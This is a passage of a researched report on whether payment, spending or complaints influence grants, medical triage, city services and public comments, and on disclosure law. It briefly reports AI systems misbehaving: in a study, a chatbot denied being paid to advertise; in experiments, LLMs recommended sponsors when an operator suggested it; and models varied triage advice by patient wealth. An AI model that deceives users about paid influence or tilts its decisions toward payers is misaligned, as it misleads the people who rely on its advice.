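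NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few people, so it can stop extreme cases while doing little to slow general growth in applications. It also applies to individuals rather than institutions, so a university with 500 eligible researchers can still submit 3,000 applications a year and spend as much as it likes on each one.

Under the same notice, NIH won't treat proposals substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce. An unenforceable ban mostly disadvantages honest applicants, perhaps especially those who can't pay a person to do the AI's work.

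The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, offers an early example of a cap on submissions. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

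Submissions still rose 4.4% in a month, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen faster without the cap, so one month doesn't show that the cap failed. But the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it counts only the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can avoid it by taking turns to submit. NIH's limit is harder to avoid this way because it applies to every researcher who leads a project, including joint leaders.

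To discourage weak applications, La Caixa bars researchers whose proposals scored below 5.50 out of 8 in the 2026 competition from leading one in 2027. The threshold will rise to 6.00 for the following edition. This penalises careless applications without restricting strong applicants, but reviewers disagree so much that it will also exclude some people who were merely unlucky.

### Lotteries near the funding line

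Some funders choose at random among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Suppose a foundation has 40 grants to award. If it funds the top 40 applications, moving from 45th place to 38th turns a rejection into a grant, so applicants near the cutoff have a strong reason to pay for more polish. If it instead funds the top 20 and draws the other 20 winners at random from those ranked 21st to 60th, an applicant in either place has a 50% chance, so paying to move from one to the other gains nothing.

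The lottery doesn't remove the incentive altogether. Rising from 61st place to 60th raises an applicant's chance of funding from zero to 50%, and rising from 21st to 20th raises it from 50% to 100%. There are now two cutoffs instead of one, and crossing either is worth half as much as crossing the original. A lottery also rewards people who enter many times, so it needs a cap on applications.

Some experts at la Caixa suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the AI screening. The foundation decided against it because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature. It also rejected a draw after peer review, because interviews often change the order. In 2020, shortlisted projects moved by an average of nearly four places out of 12 between the written reviews and the final ranking. That could mean interviews reveal something useful, or that the ranking is partly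 luck. If it is partly luck, a draw would do less harm than the foundation fears.

The arithmetic shows how a lottery changes the incentive to spend, but measuring how much it changes which institutions win requires trials. The most useful evidence here would be results from trials that compare winners' institutions before and after a lottery.

Sandström and Thelwall suggest using LLM scores to break ties between similar proposals, and Thelwall and colleagues raise the possibility of using them in place of random selection. An LLM may pick the proposal that experts prefer slightly more often than chance. But its 57% to 61% success rate covers all kinds of pairs, and it would probably do worse on proposals that experts find hard to separate. Applicants could also tailor their text to the model, and the model might respond to prestige, whereas money can't improve an applicant's chances in a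 fair draw.

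## Do triage and public-service systems favour people who spend or complain more?

Money can affect how a hospital's software ranks patients if the software treats past spending on their care as evidence of how much care they need. Unlike grant applicants, who know that they are competing and can decide how much to spend, many patients don't know that they are being ranked, and nobody asks them for money.

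Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every three months, and the insurer pays $9,000 a year. The other loses a day's wages for each appointment and skips most of them, so the insurer pays only $4,000. The hospital has one place left in a programme that gives patients a nurse to help them manage their illness. Software that selects the patient with the highest costs will choose the first, even though the second may need the nurse more and neither has tried to influence the decision.

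### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital.

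The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile as candidates for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

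The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of patients, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

The gap arose because health systems spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Leaving race out of the inputs couldn't fix this, because the software predicted cost instead of need. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black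 share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study compared patients by race, not income, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from money. Everyone in it had insurance, so lack of insurance can't be the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles for poor patients, such as transport, work and childcare, and also to discrimination and lower trust in the health system. A rich Black patient could also get too low a score if their doctor took their symptoms less seriously.

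### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new versions of the software, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each version ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the software predicts | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
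|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected. That group accounted for about a quarter less of the spending and 40% more of the illness than the group selected by predicted cost. Whether this is an improvement depends on the programme's purpose. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, which gave the manufacturer a reason to predict cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues say the evidence shows that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

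Doctors had the final say over many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%, so a better target could have corrected much more of the bias than the doctors did.

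The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data for 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The national data largely resolve that concern for this product, though other products may give different results.

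Obermeyer's team offered free help with removing bias from other health algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Seven years later, in January 2026, the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, called for equity audits of healthcare AI, as DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) reports.

Some health systems still choose patients for care programmes by predicted cost. UCLA's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, a trial registration, describes a method that the university's health system introduced in December 2024 for patients in Medicare Advantage, US public insurance run by private companies. Each month, software lists the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Nurses offer a random half of them a place in a care programme, and the others wait ten months unless their provider asks for earlier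 enrolment.

UCLA's programme aims to reduce patients' use of care, so predicted cost is a better measure of who merits a place there than it would be in a programme for the sickest. The trial should give good evidence on whether the programme helps expensive patients, but not on whether the same nurses would do more good for sick patients with low bills, because those patients never get on the list. UCLA could find out by adding a random sample of them.

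### How LLMs treat rich and poor patients

LLMs could bring similar problems to emergency departments, where staff use triage to decide who needs care most urgently. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites several studies that found differences by insurance status in a standard triage score assigned by staff, and a model trained on hospital records may learn those differences.

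Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended advanced tests, such as CT or MRI scans, more often for high-income patients. They more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

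An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases and scored testing recommendations from 0 (none) to 3 (advanced imaging). A high-income label raised the average score from Qwen-2-72B, an open model, by 0.22 compared with no label, equivalent to moving about one case in five up one step. The increase was 0.09 for a smaller Qwen model, and five of the nine models showed no clear differences in testing for any group.

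More testing isn't always better, since a needless scan costs money and can lead to needless treatment. The study compared the models' recommendations with each other and not with a correct answer, so the models may have recommended too many tests for rich patients, too few for poor patients, or both.

Poverty also didn't always lower a patient's priority. Across the nine models, homeless patients were slightly more likely to get an urgent rating than patients with no stated background. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave several historically marginalised groups higher urgency but less advanced testing. If a hospital followed this advice, these patients might see a doctor sooner but then get fewer scans.

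Three newer models also gave poorer patients some protection. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash all changed their urgency ratings when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status. The changes appeared to reflect an assumption that poorer patients have less access to care. This adjustment can make sense when advising someone at home, because a person without a regular doctor may have nowhere to go but the emergency department. It makes less sense in a hospital queue, where everyone has already arrived.

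Only Gemini Flash reliably changed its ratings when the prompt gave a postcode instead of stating the patient's status. The models' explanations seldom mentioned status or postcode, and an instruction to avoid bias didn't remove the effect. A hospital would therefore have to check for bias by comparing decisions on cases that differ only in the patient's status, rather than by reading the models' explanations.

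The pattern varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found that income and insurance status were among the main sources of bias in three Chinese LLMs. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients.

A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, found no clear effect of money on its advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 960 conversations, in which researchers tested 60 cases under 16 conditions. In some conditions, the patient lacked insurance or transport. These barriers had no significant effect on the advice, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), although a test of this size could miss a small effect.

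A more basic problem was that the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies. The odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were also almost 12 times as high when somebody in the conversation played down the symptoms. People who make light of their problems may therefore get less help from such a system than people who complain.

### Donors and friends of the hospital

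Even without software, hospital staff can decide to favour people who give the hospital money. Doctors use the term "VIP syndrome" for the altered care that prominent patients sometimes get. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) cites research showing that wealth, donations and connections can get people preferential access.

Gandhi and Balas tested whether an LLM would do the same. In October 2025 they asked the chat version of GPT-5 to choose between two patients for a scarce service, such as a fast appointment with a specialist or a place with a complex care team. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but varied the patients' jobs, connections, donations and other personal details. The model made 30,618 choices.

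This table shows a patient's estimated chance of selection over an otherwise identical rival. A model that ignored the detail would give 50%.

| Patient | Rival | Patient's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Major donor | Not a donor | 32.0% |
| Small regular donor | Not a donor | 47.2% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| Knows someone at the hospital | No connection | 43.2% |
| Executive, surgeon or similar | Hourly worker | 30.5% |
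| Unemployed | Hourly worker | 47.4% |

The model disfavoured people whom hospital staff sometimes favour. Donations still affected a medical decision, so a donor would do better not to mention the gift. The model also did not consistently favour the worst-off patients, since it chose unemployed patients slightly less often than hourly workers.

These percentages probably overstate what would happen in a hospital. The model had to choose one patient and couldn't draw lots or refer the case to a doctor, so even a slight preference could break a tie. It also chose the first patient listed 76.6% of the time, so a hospital could create an unfair advantage just by listing patients alphabetically.

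Nobody had told the model to value donors. In the flight experiments, many LLMs recommended sponsors after the operator suggested it. A hospital might therefore be able to reverse the result with one sentence in the system prompt, though Gandhi and Balas did not test this.

### Cities that respond to complaints

City departments rely on residents to tell them about fallen trees, potholes and leaks. If a department deals with reports in the order they arrive, it will fix a problem reported within a day sooner than an identical one reported after a week, even if no one asks for special treatment. A street where nobody reports problems may get no service.

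It is hard to measure how unfair this is, because the city doesn't know how many problems exist. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have healthy trees, or it may have residents who don't call. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Bhandaram, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate the two explanations. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the problem exists, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in the area report problems.

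A simplified version of the calculation shows why this works. Assume that people report any existing problem at a constant average rate, λ. If n problems each stay open for T days after the first report and attract d further reports in total, then:

λ = d / (nT)

The average wait between a tree's fall and the first report is then 1/λ. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported trees, and each tree stays on the ground for 10 days after the first report. Residents of the first neighbourhood send 300 further reports in that time, so λ is 0.3 reports per tree per day. Residents of the second send 100, so λ is 0.1. A fallen tree therefore goes unreported for about 3 days on average in the first neighbourhood and 10 days in the second. Even if crews respond equally fast to both, trees stay on the ground almost a week longer on average in the second.

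The same rates give an estimate of how many problems the city never hears about. If residents clear a tree themselves after L days, the chance that nobody reports it first is e^(−λL). If L is 10 days, the city misses about 5% of the trees in the first neighbourhood and 37% in the second.

Liu and Bhandaram applied their method to more than 100,000 reports made to New York City's parks department and more than 900,000 made to two Chicago departments. People in some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as people in others, even after allowing for the characteristics of each incident. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates, more white residents and higher population density.

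These are correlations, so higher income may not itself cause faster reporting. The link with density can be explained without favouritism, because more people walk past each tree in a crowded district. A tree there may also endanger more people, which would be a good reason to remove it first.

The duplicate method has its own weakness, because it assumes that people report a known problem as readily as a new one. If residents of one district check online, see that the city already knows about a tree and don't report it, the method will underestimate how quickly they report new problems. The method must also count repeat calls from the same resident as one report, or it will overestimate how quickly that neighbourhood reports problems.

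A city could use such estimates to correct its priorities. In the example, if residents report 63 trees in the second neighbourhood, about 100 have probably fallen (63 ÷ 0.63), and the city could assign inspectors based on the larger number. It could also rank each tree by how long it has probably been down, adding about 3 days in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. It would have to send inspectors on regular rounds to find the trees that nobody reports. These rounds would make the service fairer, but inspectors would probably find fewer problems per hour than they would by following up reports.

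The number of reports can still help a city judge how serious a problem is, if the city allows for how often people in each neighbourhood usually report problems. Over 10 days, an ordinary fallen tree gets three further reports in the first neighbourhood and one in the second. Three further reports in the second neighbourhood therefore suggest that the tree is blocking something important.

### Twenty thousand comments on an air rule

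Public agencies also ask people to comment on proposed rules. The comments can supply facts the agencies have missed, and they give some idea of what the public wants. Organised campaigns have long tried to influence agencies by sending large numbers of similar letters. AI makes such letters cheaper to produce and easier to vary.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances, according to Planning Magazine. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by GovTech, found that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the plan came from CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

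The agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Campaigners asked prosecutors in February 2026 to find out who had paid for the campaign and whose names it had used without consent. State lawmakers made a similar request in March, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). "Astroturf" means a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one.

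Three denials in a small sample are a serious warning, but they aren't enough to show how many of the 20,000 comments were sent without the named sender's consent. Many may have come from real people who agreed with the message and let the software write it. We also don't know whether the comments changed the result. One member changing sides would have produced a tie, but members who voted against the rule may have had other reasons.

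### Counting comments or reading arguments

An agency that receives thousands of comments may want software to sort them, and the software's design determines how much a campaign gains by sending more of them. For example, a campaign might send 20,000 comments that make the same three arguments in different words, while 40 other people point out that the agency used the wrong figure for the cost of installing a heater.

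Some software labels each comment as for or against the rule and reports the totals. The board would learn of the 20,000 opponents, but the mistake about heaters would be lost in the remaining 0.2%. Such a system would reward lobbying, because each extra copy would strengthen the campaign's position without adding anything relevant to merit.

Another kind groups comments that make the same argument and reports each argument once, with the best evidence for it. The board would see four arguments, including the one about the cost figure, and another 10,000 copies of the first three would change nothing. A refund agent should likewise judge a customer's sixth message by whether it adds a relevant fact.

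Grouping can fail if the software mistakes new wording for a new argument. A program that looks only for identical text would treat 20,000 AI-written variations as 20,000 separate comments. An agency can test for this before relying on a system by having it summarise three versions of the same set of comments: the original, one with 5,000 reworded copies of an existing comment added, and one with a single new argument added. The copies should not change the list of arguments in the summary, but the new argument should appear on it.

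Some agencies will still want to know how many people oppose a rule, especially if elected officials sit on the board. That is reasonable, but counting comments is a poor way to find out, just as counting reports is a poor way to estimate how many trees have fallen. People choose whether to write, and a campaign can pay to increase the number who do. A survey of randomly chosen residents would give a better estimate.

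## Do disclosure rules keep payment out of decisions?

A public agency can choose to ignore how many letters a campaign sends. But booking sites and chatbots may depend on sellers' money, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States mostly let them take it as long as they tell people. For example, an operator can sell a place at the top of a list but can't pretend the seller earned it on merit.

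### What EU law requires

Several EU laws deal with payment for prominence, and they inform different people.

| Law | Who gets the information | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2019/1150 on platforms and businesses, Article 5 | Sellers | Explain the main factors behind the ranking and, if sellers can pay to influence it, how they can pay and what effect this has |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Annex I, point 11a | Consumers | Clearly disclose advertisements in search results and any payment specifically for a higher rank |
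| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 26 | Users of online platforms | Label each advertisement and name the advertiser and whoever paid |
| DSA, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | Explain in the terms of service what mainly determines recommendations and how users can change them |

The rule on search results is the strictest because it is in Annex I, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the hidden payment changed anyone's choice. According to the preamble to the 2019 directive that added the rule, a higher commission in return for a higher rank counts as payment, so the permanent boost in the Danish study would need disclosure. A general membership fee doesn't count unless its purpose is to secure a higher rank. Platforms that bundle rank with other benefits in a "partner programme" could therefore argue that the fee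 isn't payment for rank.

None of these rules clearly requires platforms to quantify how payment affects ranking. Article 5 requires a description of payment's effects but doesn't oblige platforms to reveal their algorithms. A platform might write that a higher commission "improves visibility" without saying that it moves an average hotel up 140 places. Disclosure to sellers can also increase payment, since a hotel that learns its rivals can buy a higher ranking has a reason to buy one too. The European Commission proposed repealing Regulation 2019/1150 in November 2025, arguing that newer laws largely overlap with it.

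These rules apply less clearly to chatbots. EU consumer law defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so a chatbot that names three hotels is arguably ranking them. But the DSA's labelling rule covers online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public, so it may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

The Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure. Its Article 6(5) bars "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the Commission, from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. These rules stop a platform from favouring itself, but they don't clearly stop it from selling boosts to every hotel on the same terms.

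### Rankings sold as objective in the United States

The main US law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and doesn't mention rankings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

In 2020 the FTC used this law against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The site described its rankings as objective, but the FTC alleged that companies could pay for higher positions and ratings. LendEDU's operators settled for $350,000, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

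FTC staff applied the same reasoning to chatbots in non-binding guidance in 2023, writing that people should know if an answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. Section 5 is easier to use against an operator that has claimed to be impartial than against one that promises little and lets customers assume it is impartial.

### Trivago's green price

Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, tried several times to disclose the role of payment, and an Australian judge found every attempt inadequate. The site listed offers from different booking sites for the same hotel and showed one in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago each time someone clicked their offer, and they bid against each other on the amount. If a bid was below Trivago's minimum, the offer didn't appear.

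In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia found that payment was a very significant factor in choosing which offer Trivago displayed in green. Even on the analysis more favourable to Trivago, payment accounted for 34% to 45% of the importance of all factors. A cheaper offer existed in 66.8% of listings, counting offers that Trivago had filtered out.

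Trivago argued that a booking site's bid indicated the quality of its offer, which is close to the economic defence of ranking boosts. The judge gave this very little weight because, apart from price, the algorithm used no information about what might make one offer better than another. The argument was also weaker here than it is for boosts, because the competing offers were all for the same hotel.

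The table shows Trivago's main attempts to correct the impression that the green offer was the best one.

| Date | What Trivago added | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | A note, visible when the cursor was over a button, that mentioned "compensation" from booking sites | People might never see it, and it didn't say that Trivago received the money or how much this mattered |
| December 2017 | The price of the cheapest offer in the list of further deals, in small black type | Many people might miss it or assume that the green offer was better in some other way |
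| October 2018 | A link to a page about the ranking | The page mentioned payment last and didn't say that Trivago left out offers with low bids |
| April 2019 | The words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the button | They drew attention to the same inadequate note and page |

The Federal Court of Australia set the penalty at A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). People had clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times in under three years, and 93% of those clicks were on the green offer. About 57 million clicks were on a green offer that wasn't the cheapest.

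The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which brought the case, had asked for at least A$90 million, while Trivago had suggested no more than A$15 million. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties*, Trivago admitted to earning about A$58 million from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest, and consumers overpaid by about A$38 million. The A$44.7 million penalty was smaller than the income from those clicks. Trivago would have earned some of that income anyway, because cheaper booking sites also paid for clicks, so it isn't clear whether its extra income exceeded the penalty. The penalty went to the government, not to the travellers who had overpaid.

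The court also banned Trivago for five years from presenting an offer as the cheapest or best when it is neither, but not from using payment to choose which offer to highlight. The judge rejected one of the ACCC's claims for the period after July 2018, when Trivago's television advertising had ended, because the evidence no longer showed that the company was presenting its comparison as impartial. An operator can reduce its legal risk by promising less, even if payment influences its results as much as before.

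### Paid checkmarks and paid reach

The European Commission's case against X also concerned what a paid feature led people to believe. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision of its kind under the DSA. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks the fine down into €45 million for the blue checkmark, €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data and €35 million for an inadequate public record of advertisements.

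The Commission objected that anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids deceptive design. The case was not about whether paying accounts ranked higher. The other two grounds for the fine still matter to that question, because outsiders need data from X to measure how far paying accounts' posts spread and to see who pays for advertisements.

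X appealed to the EU's General Court. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal, and the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Two months earlier, the Commission had approved X's plan to comply with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

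BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argued in July 2026 that paid reach is advertising. If that is right, platforms would have to label boosted posts and say who paid for them. The DSA defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information". A payment to promote one hotel fits this definition fairly well. A subscription to X fits less well, because it buys several features rather than the promotion of a particular post.

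BEUC's reading would serve the rule's purpose better, since readers have the same interest in knowing about the payment in both cases. A regulator would still have to show that subscribers get extra reach, and X's published ranking code doesn't settle whether they do.

### Do people notice the label?

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a label makes people aware of advertising in a chatbot's answers. The researchers asked 179 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, without telling them the study was about advertising. They randomly gave each person a chatbot with no advertisements, one that worked products into its answers, or one that did this and showed a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

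About half of the people who had the labelled version didn't notice the link, and almost nobody clicked on it; the researchers reported between two and four clicks. Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

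People rated GPT-4o more credible and helpful when it included unlabelled advertisements than when it included none. They rated the labelled version lower than the unlabelled one. A company that labels its advertisements clearly may therefore lose some of its users' trust, which gives it a reason to keep the label small.

About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, far more than clicked on the link. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A disclosure label does little good if the chatbot denies the payment when asked.

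The experiment tested only one label design, and a larger label inside the answer might work better. Each of the six groups had about 30 people, and both models are now old. The chatbot also advertised whenever the product was even remotely relevant. If a commercial service advertised less often, its users might find the advertisements less annoying but harder to spot. The study measured opinions rather than purchases, so it doesn't show how much money a better label would save anyone.

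In a talk about their paper *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues proposed restricting advertising where the stakes are high, such as in health advice. The drug advertisements support this idea, since they swayed several models' treatment choices despite being clearly labelled.

### What disclosure does to advice

People who notice a conflict of interest also have to know how much to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

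Advisers with a reason to exaggerate exaggerated more when they had to disclose that reason. The volunteers they advised discounted the advice, but by too little, and earned less than volunteers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or raised their figures because they expected the volunteers to discount them.

Once a site labels its paid results, the managers who set the size of a ranking boost may feel less guilty about selling a larger one.

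Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Someone scrolling through a list of hotels probably feels little of this pressure, but a friendly chatbot might create more.

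Experiments on readers have had mixed results. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found that doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary of a trial said that industry had paid for it, even if the trial was rigorous. John and colleagues (2019) found that a medical journal's peer reviewers who saw authors' declarations of conflicts of interest rated papers about the same as reviewers who didn't.

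The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), which found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest avoided it more often when they would have to disclose it. A company might likewise stop selling ranking boosts if it had to tell customers about each one and expected them to notice and object. Trivago seems to have expected that they wouldn't, since it kept changing the explanation while payment continued to influence the ranking. Disclosure can even encourage payment. In the bribery game, members offered more once they could see that a bribe worked.

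### Benefits and emergency triage

A notice about how a hospital ranks emergency patients would be little help to them, because they usually can't go elsewhere the way a traveller who distrusts a booking site can. The EU's AI Act regulates these decision systems directly. Its Annex III classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients are also high-risk.

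Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, check their data for harmful bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Operators must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell those it affects that it is in use. Public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

None of these duties mentions payment. They could still apply to software that uses past spending as a proxy for medical need, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on property. Nobody yet knows whether regulators will treat a bias towards richer patients as this kind of discrimination.

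The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs triage software before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely.

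The same regulation makes audits somewhat easier by allowing operators to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the AI Act allowed only suppliers of high-risk systems to do this. The audit that found racial bias in the American health score depended on knowing patients' race, and a European hospital could use the new permission to repeat it.

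Hotel rankings and refund agents are not on the high-risk list. Research grants probably aren't either, since they are hardly essential public assistance.

### Can anyone legally bribe or lobby software?

Bribery laws are written for cases in which a person takes the bribe. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 covers offering an advantage to "another person" to get someone to perform a duty improperly. The main US federal law covers corruptly giving something of value to a public official, directly or indirectly. An AI agent is neither a person nor an official under these laws.

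If a member of the traders' association bribed the agent that collects its dues, no human official would have agreed to the bribe, and the money might belong to the association. A prosecutor would have trouble identifying who took the bribe. The case would be simpler if an employee had set up the agent to collect such payments and kept the money.

Lawmakers have dealt with a similar gap in fraud law. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no human reads them. Germany created a separate offence of computer fraud because its ordinary fraud offence requires deceiving a person. A customer who lies to a refund agent about a broken kettle to get money could therefore be guilty of fraud. But if the same customer truthfully says the kettle is undamaged and offers the agent a tip, nobody has been deceived, and bribery law seems to have no equivalent provision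 for machines.

Legal scholars disagree about who should be responsible when an AI agent behaves badly. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of conduct. On that view, an association that carelessly let its agent accept payments would be responsible for the result. O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons, and that developers should design them to obey. An agent doing an official's job would then have to refuse anything the official is required to refuse.

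Neither proposal settles whether the person who offers the money commits bribery, and no court seems to have decided the question. A legislature could answer it by extending the offence to payments meant to corrupt an automated decision.

Lobbying registers have a similar gap when they define lobbying by who is contacted. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act covers communications to certain federal officials and excludes comments filed in public proceedings. The UK's register for consultant lobbyists covers communications to ministers and the most senior civil servants. A consultant who writes thousands of comments to sway the software an agency uses to sort them might not have to register in either country.

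The EU's Transparency Register defines lobbying by its aim. It covers activities, including organised campaigns, meant to influence the policies or decisions of EU institutions, so it would probably cover an attempt to influence the institutions' software. Registered organisations also give estimates of what they spend on lobbying.

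## Which safeguards can be built into the system, and do they work?

Disclosure rules mostly allow operators to take sellers' money, so whether payment changes a decision often depends on how the operator builds the system. The operator chooses what the software reads, who can contact it and who can inspect it. These choices can block some of the ways applicants influence decisions, but no single choice blocks them all.

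### Keeping revenue out of the answer

An operator can sell advertising while keeping it separate from the software that makes decisions. OpenAI promised to do this before it put advertisements in ChatGPT. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company also promised to label advertisements and keep them away from topics such as health and politics.

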